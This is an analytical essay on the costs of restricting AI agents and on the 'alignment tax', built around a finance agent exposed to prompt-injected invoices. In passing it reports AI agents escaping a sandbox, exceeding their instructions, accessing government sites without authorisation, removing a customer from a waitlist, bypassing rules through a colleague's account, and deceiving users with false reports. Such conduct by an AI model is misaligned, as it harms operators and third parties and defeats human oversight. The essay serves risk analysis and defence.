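The operator could also relax the rule partially instead of keeping or dropping it. For example, most of the 30 failed tasks might involve new suppliers whom nobody has added to the approved list. The operator could then let the agent email any address that purchasing staff have entered in the supplier register, but only to send a standard payment notice with no attachment.

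If this exception recovers 24 of the 30 tasks, it saves 24 × $40 = $960 a month. But a fraudster might get a false address into the register. If that raises the monthly probability of a fraud by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss rises by $200 a month.

| Option | Capability cost | Expected fraud loss | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Rule without exceptions | $1,305 | $1,000 | $2,305 |
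| Rule with the narrow exception | $345 | $1,200 | $1,545 |

The operator should compare an exception with the strict rule, not just with having no rule. If it instead approved every address at a free email service, it might recover the same 24 tasks but raise the risk by a full point. The total would then be $3,345, which is better than having no rule but $1,040 worse than the strict rule. An administrator who checked only whether the rule still did some good would wrongly accept this exception.

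### Finding the smallest change that fixes a denial

Shen and colleagues built Multiview (2023) to help administrators find narrow fixes when a system wrongly refuses someone access. It works in a virtual copy of the system, in four steps:

1. It switches off access checks and retries the refused request, to find out which rule caused the refusal.
2. It loosens that rule in different ways, by giving the user another role, allowing more actions, or making an exception for the file or page.
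3. It discards any change that grants more than necessary.
4. It tests what else each remaining change would allow.

The third step needs a definition of "more". Let *R*(*c*) be the set of all requests that a configuration *c* allows. If two configurations both fix the problem and *R*(*c*₁) is a subset of *R*(*c*₂), then *c*₁ is at least as safe, and Multiview can drop *c*₂. But often neither set contains the other. For example, one configuration may give a user a more powerful role, while another adds powers to the user's existing role and so affects everyone who has it. In such cases Multiview reports both options, and the administrator has to choose.

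For the finance agent, adding one supplier's address permits less than approving a whole email service, which permits less than deleting the rule. The payment-notice exception doesn't fit into this order because it lets the agent send one kind of message to many suppliers, while adding an address lets it send anything to one. The operator has to estimate the risk of each.

Multiview diagnosed 89 of 112 real cases involving files, web servers and databases, and offered between one and ten fixes for each. Thirteen of the 23 failures involved components it didn't support. On a university's course websites, it checked the side effects of proposed changes in 29 seconds. A full check would have needed 5.05 billion test requests, but Multiview needed only 18,348 because it skipped those the changes couldn't affect.

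People can still ignore the warnings. In the experiment described earlier, the one participant who made an insecure fix with a Multiview report had disregarded its section on side effects. The experiment also didn't involve AI agents. Multiview can't reliably reproduce decisions that depend on the time or on the number of earlier requests, and many agent policies have such rules.

### When the probability is unknown

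The probability of fraud is the least certain number in the email calculation. The operator can count failed tasks, but its records contain too few frauds to estimate a monthly risk of 2%. The chance of a year without fraud is 78% without the rule and 94% with it, so one such year does little to show which risk the operator faces. By the formula used for log-only trials, the operator would need about 50 years without a fraud to establish, with 95% confidence, that the monthly risk is below 0.5%.

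Estimating the number of attacks separately from their success rate can help. If the agent receives four hostile invoices a month and each has a 0.5% chance of leading to a fraud, the monthly risk is about 2%. The operator can estimate the number of hostile invoices from its email filters and measure how often the agent obeys them by planting attacks in a test copy. But real attackers adapt, so the tests may miss the attack that eventually works.

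Different guesses about the risk of fraud can change the decision. The earlier example of a team that pays for a rule but gets little of its benefit assumed that the rule cut the yearly risk of fraud from 10% to 2%. On that assumption, the rule prevents $1,333 in losses a month, only $28 more than its capability cost. Counting failed tasks more precisely wouldn't show whether the rule is worth keeping, because the uncertainty about fraud is much larger.

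Operators should also consider the average risk reduction, weighted by probability, and not only the most likely one. Suppose the operator thinks the rule has an 80% chance of lowering the monthly risk by 0.2 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 4 points. The most likely reduction gives a benefit of $400 a month, which favours dropping the rule. The average reduction is 0.96 points, which gives a benefit of $1,920 a month and favours keeping it.

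If the operator still can't decide, it matters which mistake it could undo. It can later relax a rule that proves unnecessary, but it can't retrieve bank details that the agent has sent to a fraudster. This is a reason to keep an existing rule, but only while somebody is collecting better evidence.

### Where to set fixed limits

For some actions, an operator may prefer a fixed limit, which is a restriction that staff can't weigh against lost work case by case. One example is a ban on deleting the company's payment ledger and its backups. If losing them would cost $50 million and the ban costs as much as the email rule, the ban breaks even if it prevents one such loss about every 3,200 years. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, but the operator can still see that the ban is worthwhile, because almost any realistic risk would be large enough to justify it.

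Averages also hide the possibility of ruin. A $50 million loss once in 3,200 years and a steady cost of $1,305 a month have the same expected value, but a company that could pay the monthly cost indefinitely might go bankrupt after the single loss.

An action doesn't need a fixed limit just because it is irreversible. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. To get its user a place, it also removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. This was unfair to the other customer, but the harm was small. Sending an email is also irreversible, and an agent barred from every irreversible action would be of little use.

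The argument for fixed limits is also easy to abuse, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any permission. One safeguard is to require a concrete account of how the agent could cause the harm with the tools it has. The operator should also measure how much fixed limits reduce the agent's capability, since a less restrictive limit may give the same protection. For example, the operator could let the agent archive old ledger entries but never delete them.

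### What official guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sets out what the agencies want operators to do. Its main recommendations on permissions are:

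- Give each agent only the permissions its task needs, and remove any temporary extra permissions as soon as they are no longer needed.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use.
- Classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval for those with a high impact.
- Let designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary.
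- Restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.
- State in policy who owns the risk.

One of the agencies' invented scenarios resembles the finance example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments.

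The agencies don't explain how to weigh a restriction against lost work. They provide no incident probabilities, and they tell organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature. That is a sensible default when nobody knows the probabilities, but it doesn't help the finance operator decide whether to accept the payment-notice exception. Read strictly, the guidance would rule out the whole agent, because the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and writing to suppliers about payments doesn't fit that description.

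In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to "balance innovation with security" and suggested live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Such monitoring could let an operator restrict an agent only when something looks wrong.

### Tightening access during a task

Microsoft announced controls of this kind on 19 October 2026 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, a post by Abdo (2026), one of its vice presidents. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three parts. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent authority only for its current assignment, only for as long as the work takes, and never beyond that of the employee who sponsors it. Dynamic Agent Risk continually assesses the agent's activity, using signals from the company's devices, networks and data. Dynamic Conditional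 Access uses that assessment to narrow the agent's access or ask for human approval during the task.

For example, an agent that has read an untrusted document might lose permission to change company data but keep permission to read it. At the highest levels of risk, the company could isolate or stop the agent. Dynamic Permissions was still in preview in mid-November (Bradley, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, 2026).

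The attraction is that a restriction costs little while it is off. If the finance operator applied the email rule only in tasks that a risk score flags, and the score flagged a fifth of ordinary tasks at random, the capability cost would fall from $1,305 to about $261 a month. But the rule would protect the company only in the flagged tasks. To beat a permanent rule, the score would have to flag enough attacks:

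share of attacks flagged × $3,000 − $261 > $1,695

Using the score is better than the permanent rule only if the score flags more than about 65% of attacks. The company would gain $2,139 a month if the score flagged 80%, but only $939 if it flagged 40%.

EconoTimes reports no test results for Microsoft's controls, so it is unclear whether they would meet such a threshold. The operator would need to test them on its own agent. A restriction imposed halfway through a task may also cause failures that a permanent one doesn't. For example, the finance agent might record a payment and then lose permission to send email, leaving the supplier without a notice. The agent can plan around a permanent rule because it is in force from the start.

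### Keeping a restriction in force

Even when a restriction is worth its capability cost, people can still remove it after a few complaints, for the same reasons they loosen or bypass controls. Several steps might prevent this, but most are inferred from studies of office security, and there don't seem to be published trials that compare agents with and without these steps.

| Step | Does the May 2026 guidance include it? | What supports it |
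|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | Yes, as risk ownership | Inference from interviews with employees |
| Publish the cost | No | Inference |
| Choose the smallest fix | Yes, as least privilege | Experiment with 20 people, on servers |
| Make exceptions expire | Partly, for credentials and delegated authority | Inference |
| Log emergency access | No specific advice | Inference |
| Track bypass | Partly, through audits of permission changes | Inference |
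| Measure again after changes | Yes, for tests of agents | Benchmark results that differ between models |

The owner should be a named person who is accountable for both the lost work and the fraud risk. In the finance example, that might be the head of finance, as long as fraud losses count against the department's results. Someone accountable for only one of the two would have the lopsided incentives described earlier.

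Publishing a restriction's cost lets the people affected challenge it. The operator could post a short notice that the email rule causes 30 failed tasks a month, costs $1,305 and prevents an estimated $3,000 in losses, along with the owner's name and the next review date. A clerk who thinks the rule causes 60 failures could then ask the owner to check. The company could also compensate the department. If the department would bear only a tenth of a fraud loss, it gets $300 of the monthly benefit but pays the full $1,305, so a monthly transfer of $1,005 would leave it no worse off than without the rule.

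Exceptions need an end date because their risks add up. If the operator grants two a month and each adds 0.05 points of risk, 24 will be in force after a year, adding 1.2 points. That cancels most of the 1.5-point reduction the rule was meant to achieve. If each exception lasts three months, no more than six are in force at once, adding 0.3 points. An exception that expires without warning can break legitimate work, so the owner should first check the log to see how often the agent uses it. An unused exception can lapse with little risk to current work, but if the agent uses it every week, the permanent policy probably needs to change.

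Emergency access, or break-glass access, lets an authorised person override a restriction at once and explain later. Suppose a bank needs a document within an hour to recover a stolen payment, but the bank's email address isn't on the approved list. Lifting the email rule for that hour gives up about $4 of expected protection, if attacks are equally likely at any time. Forgetting to restore the rule gives up $3,000 a month, so the override should end automatically. The log should record who used the override, why, and what the agent sent. Only a person should be able to start the override, and that person should confirm the emergency through another channel, because fraudsters often fake urgency.

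Frequent overrides suggest that a rule is wrong, but when several departments' rules apply to the same request, it may be hard to tell which one caused the refusal. Balasubramaniam and Fong (2013), in *A White-Box Policy Analysis and its Efficient Implementation*, developed a method for determining whether a particular rule takes part in a combined decision and what result that rule gives. They list reducing break-glass access (emergency overrides) among its uses. Their experiments compared the speed of two versions of the analysis, so they don't show whether it reduces these overrides in practice.

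To track bypass, the operator needs records from outside the agent. If a clerk moves work to a personal agent, the operator won't see it in the flip count but can detect it from the accounting system. If 1,000 invoices arrive and the official agent handles only 950, somebody is handling the other 50 another way. The owner can ask why before blaming anyone, since staff who expect punishment will hide the next workaround better. The operator should also compare the agent's current settings with the approved ones each month to catch saved rules that undo a restriction.

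The whole calculation needs repeating when the model, the tools or the mix of tasks changes. If a new model finds another route for 20 of the 30 failed tasks, the rule's capability cost falls to $515 a month:

10 × $40 + 30 × $2 + 110 × $0.50 = $515

The payment-notice exception might then recover only 4 tasks, saving $160 while still adding $200 of expected loss. The operator should withdraw it, even though it was a good decision under the old model. A change can also make the rule more expensive, for instance if the company takes on hundreds of new suppliers in a month.

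## What do these costs say about the alignment tax?

Researchers have mostly measured the alignment tax as a loss that a developer accepts while training a model. An operator who restricts a finished agent also loses performance, money and time, but can decide how much to give up on each task and can end the losses by changing a setting. Whether both kinds of loss should be called an alignment tax depends on what we want the term to explain.

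### How the term developed

The EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning a very general AI would add significantly to its development time. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. The tax is whatever a person loses by insisting on an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want", which Christiano contrasted with one that is merely competent or intelligent.

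LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless. Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes: persuade companies and governments to accept it, or do research to reduce it.

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the cost by what the developer gives up:

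- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one that is aligned well enough to release.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. Its example is training the most advanced AI systems to have human values. It rates this approach as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working.

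Leike also suggested a way to put a price on lost performance, which is to measure how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to make *n* attempts instead of one on a share *q* of its tasks, and keeps the best, then:

tax = *q* × (*n* − 1)

Attempting every task twice is therefore a 100% tax. If a tenth of tasks take four attempts and the rest take one, the formula gives 30%. Leike gives 40%, which is right if the four attempts follow a failed first attempt.

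Development taxes can shrink as a share of total development cost as models grow. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, added roughly 5 to 20% to the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The time tax had also fallen, from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. But Leike warned that it wouldn't keep falling, since at some point more capable models need new alignment techniques.

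### What training studies measured

Early studies compared benchmark scores before and after alignment training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on sample answers written by people and on people's rankings of its outputs. According to Leike, the first version did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation than it had before this training. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training recovered most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it encourages people to use more capable but unaligned models.

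Larger models seemed to lose less capability. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2021 that larger models did not incur significant alignment taxes. Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found in 2022 that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered the benchmark scores of small models but raised those of their larger ones on tests without worked examples. These models were much weaker than today's, and the tests were mostly short questions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

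An alignment tax can still appear in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) took models that had already learned to reason and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but less accurate on reasoning problems. Training on short refusals made them safer than training on safe answers with written-out reasoning, but it reduced accuracy more. The order of training may matter, because the safety training came last and could overwrite what the models had just learned.

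For agents, the 2026 training experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Tu and Tu found little or no alignment tax. Tu and Tu's model completed far more tasks, but its training also gave it practice at that kind of task. To isolate the effect of the penalty for excess authority, we would need to compare the model with one that had the same practice but no penalty.

InstructGPT raises the same problem because its training made it both safer and more helpful. A developer can report an alignment tax of almost any size by choosing a suitable baseline.

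### Paying in training or in deployment

An alignment tax that comes from training generally applies to everyone who uses the model. Suppose a developer could train the email rule into a model that 1,000 companies use for finance work, and the rule would cost each company $1,305 a month, as in the finance example. The rule prevents $3,000 of expected fraud a month at 200 of the companies and $300 at each of the other 800. If the developer trains the rule in, the companies lose a total of $1,305,000 a month to prevent $840,000 of expected fraud. If each company decides for itself, only the 200 adopt the rule, and their combined net gain is $339,000 a month.

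The second arrangement's weakness is that people can switch the rule off. If staff at a quarter of the 200 companies bypass it, the gain falls to about $254,000, which is still better than training the rule into the model. A quarter is not an extreme guess, given how often users of coding agents turn off permission checks. But the calculation assumes that each company bears its own fraud losses. If an agent's mistakes mainly hurt outsiders, too few companies will adopt the rule, and a tax they can't avoid may be the better choice.

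Extra computing also does less to make up for a restriction than for a loss of skill. A model that has become slightly worse at translation may translate well on its second attempt, but a hundred attempts won't let an agent send an email that a rule forbids. Leike's measure therefore works for some losses in the benchmark tests, such as those of agents that handled variables clumsily, but fails for tasks that the policy rules out. More computing helps with those tasks only if the agent can find a permitted way to do them.

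Operators also face the other two taxes. The work of compiling the approved list and keeping it current is a development tax. If the company won't use a new agent until it has tested the rule for a month, the delay is a time tax.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose a limit that falls between the two. They rewrite some of the large tables of numbers inside a language model as a sum of simpler parts, in a fixed order:

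*W*(*g*) = part 1 + part 2 + … + part *g*

The operator chooses *g* for each request. A high *g* gives the full model, and a low *g* makes some of its internal computations unreachable without changing its weights. The aim is to use the lowest average *g* that still meets a required level of performance. This applies the principle of least privilege to the model's own abilities instead of its tools.

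A model trained only at full strength tends to break down when parts are missing, so Rauba and colleagues train it at both full strength and a randomly chosen lower setting in each step. After this training, the operator can adjust how much capability the model gives up on each request, as with an external policy. They report suppressing particular abilities with limited damage to others. But *g* provides no protection if the operator leaves it at the maximum.

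### Do restrictions count as an alignment tax?

These costs probably don't count as an alignment tax on Christiano's original definition. The email rule doesn't change what the finance agent is trying to do. If the agent wanted to help a fraudster, it would still want to under the rule, and it might look for a route the rule doesn't cover. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah notes that Christiano applies the tax to alignment and not to competence. Much of the danger from prompt injection is a matter of competence in this sense, because the agent is trying to serve its user but a line of text in an invoice fools it.

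Counting restrictions as part of the alignment tax could also give a false picture of how hard alignment is. Suppose a tight sandbox lowers an agent's completion rate by one percentage point, and a company reports "an alignment tax of 1%". The result would show that containing this agent barely reduces its performance on these tasks, but it wouldn't measure what it would take to give the agent better aims. A model with worse aims may need more restrictions, so some of the performance lost in deployment may result from alignment work that the developer didn't do. Shah hopes that a well-aligned system would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions. An operator could then drop some of its approval rules, but would still need protection against outsiders who trick the agent.

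The case for including restrictions in the alignment tax is that developers and customers face the same choice whether a cost comes from alignment or from restrictions. Leike counts the conservative safety measures on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as a performance tax because they made some legitimate uses harder. A customer whose request fails doesn't care whether the model refused it or a filter stopped it. LessWrong also treats "safety tax" as another name for the alignment tax. Companies combine alignment with restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as layers of one defence.

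The broad meaning of "alignment tax" is more useful for predicting whether a company will adopt safety measures, because its managers compare whole products. Reports on progress in alignment itself should list the costs of training and of restrictions separately. Otherwise a developer could appear to have reduced the tax when it had only shifted work to its customers, who now write the policies and answer the permission prompts.

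### When the tax is zero or negative

LessWrong describes zero alignment tax as the best case, but *The case for a negative alignment tax* questions whether zero is the lower limit. Alignment can make a system more useful. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion but hadn't been trained to help. They did so even when GPT-3 was given examples of what to do. That comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have added a tax.

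Restrictions can have a similar effect when they catch an agent's mistakes, as the airline's rules did in Yu and colleagues' tests. They can also persuade people to give an agent more work. If *N* is the number of tasks people delegate and *r* is the completion rate, the output is *N* × *r*. A restriction that lowers *r* still raises output if *N* rises enough:

*N*(with) × *r*(with) > *N*(without) × *r*(without)

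The finance agent completes 90% of its tasks without the email rule and 87% with it. If the rule makes the head of finance comfortable enough to delegate 1,035 similar tasks a month instead of 1,000, the agent completes slightly more than 900, up from 900 without the rule, and the alignment tax on output is negative. Delegating longer tasks can have the same effect even if the number of tasks stays the same, because each is worth more.

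There is little evidence that this happens with real agents. Business customers who use Claude Code's automatic check do ship more code, but they chose to use it. The check also replaced manual approval, a heavier restriction, so a company that already lets its agent run without checks would not get that gain from adding one.

As with approvals, the answer depends on the baseline. If the finance department would otherwise have banned the agent, the email rule makes all 870 completed tasks possible rather than preventing 30. Suppliers of safeguards will prefer this comparison, but it is right only if someone was really about to impose the ban.

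### Do more capable models pay less?

On a fixed set of tasks, better models usually lose less to restrictions, as the benchmark tests showed. But operators give better models new tasks. In the earlier example, a new model reduced the finance agent's losses under the email rule from 30 tasks a month to 10. If the operator then adds 200 tasks that involve negotiating with new suppliers, and the rule blocks 50 that would otherwise have succeeded, the total loss is 60 tasks out of 1,200. The share of work lost rises from 3% to 5%, although the new model does better than the old one on every kind of task.

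Both trends can therefore hold at once. A test on fixed tasks shows whether the model works better under the rule than it did before. The operator's own records show how much work the rule prevents, which an operator who relies only on the test may misjudge.

Finding another route can also be a fault. If an agent's email to a supplier is blocked, posting the payment notice on the supplier's portal is sensible, but sending it from a colleague's account would be a bypass. We should expect more persistent agents to do both more often. If operators respond by closing doubtful routes, they will also close some legitimate ones, and capable models may end up under tighter restrictions than weak ones. There seem to be no published measurements of the same organisation's agents across several generations of models, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

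### How competition affects what a company will pay

A company has some reason to avoid the tax even without rivals, because a weaker or later product earns less. In a competitive market, it also risks losing customers. Leike suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there, because customers can easily switch providers. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety measures than their rival DALL·E 2, and more people adopted them, but Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways too.

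The alignment tax is heavier when computing is scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because demand was straining its capacity. If a safeguard raises the computing needed for each request by 25%, a company with no spare capacity can serve 20% fewer requests with the same machines.

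*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race between *n* teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

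In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe win by a rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it dislikes losing. More safety makes a win less dangerous but also less likely. The two effects balance when every team chooses:

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

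The two teams would do better if they agreed to choose full safety and both complied. Each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5, because no win would end in disaster. But if one team complies, the other can raise its payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.82. Such an agreement therefore needs some way to check compliance.

We can also use the model to compare Christiano's two approaches. Suppose each unit of safety reduces performance by *k* units instead of one. The level of safety is then *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e* × *k*), so research that halves *k* doubles safety, up to the maximum. In the race between two teams, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1, and each team still gives up 0.5 units of performance. The teams choose more safety even though they are no more willing to give up performance for it.

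The model leaves out that real companies release many products, share the market, and may lose customers if their agents misbehave. This gives even a selfish company a reason to accept some of the tax. But managers can't see the probability of a disaster. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that, before a release, a company is more aware of a faster rival and the chance that precautions prove unnecessary than of the benefits of precaution.

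Competition matters less for some uses. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research, which don't have to win customers. If that research would take computing worth 1% of a new model's development cost, even a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. A company could also put heavy restrictions on an agent that does internal safety work, if the work still finishes in time to be useful.

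### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the alignment tax. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

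Customers mainly gave up autonomy. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a model that people expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at handling tasks without human help. Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the release or cancelled it. A delay makes customers wait, while a cancellation may also waste some of the money spent on development. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). If it gave customers much the same improvements, they waited less than two months for them.

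Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra during such a wait, so the cost is only the value of the improvement. Suppose GPT-6.1 would have let the finance agent complete 930 tasks a month instead of 900. At $40 a task, a month's delay would cost the operator $1,200, compared with the $36,000 a month that the agent's work is already worth. The new model's tendency to exceed its instructions could easily cancel the gain. The operator would be better off waiting if that tendency raised the monthly chance of a $200,000 loss by more than 0.6 percentage points.

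Pausing training can cause a longer delay than holding back one release, because it may also delay later models. OpenAI has also paused training. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to Beaumont, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, the week before it announced the decision on GPT-6.1. It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

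OpenAI accepted these delays while its rivals were still competing with it, so competition doesn't always stop a company from accepting them. But it also looked for ways to have other companies accept similar constraints. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In the race model, this amounts to a minimum level of safety for every team. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

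In principle, OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 on time under tighter restrictions, accepting lower performance instead of a delay. For this model, that might have been a bad trade. Requiring a person to approve each consequential action would have removed much of the autonomy that made the model an improvement. It might also have missed most dangerous commands, since Anthropic's paid testers caught only about one in seven. Restrictions on tool calls also do little about deception, because a model can give the user a false report using only permitted actions.
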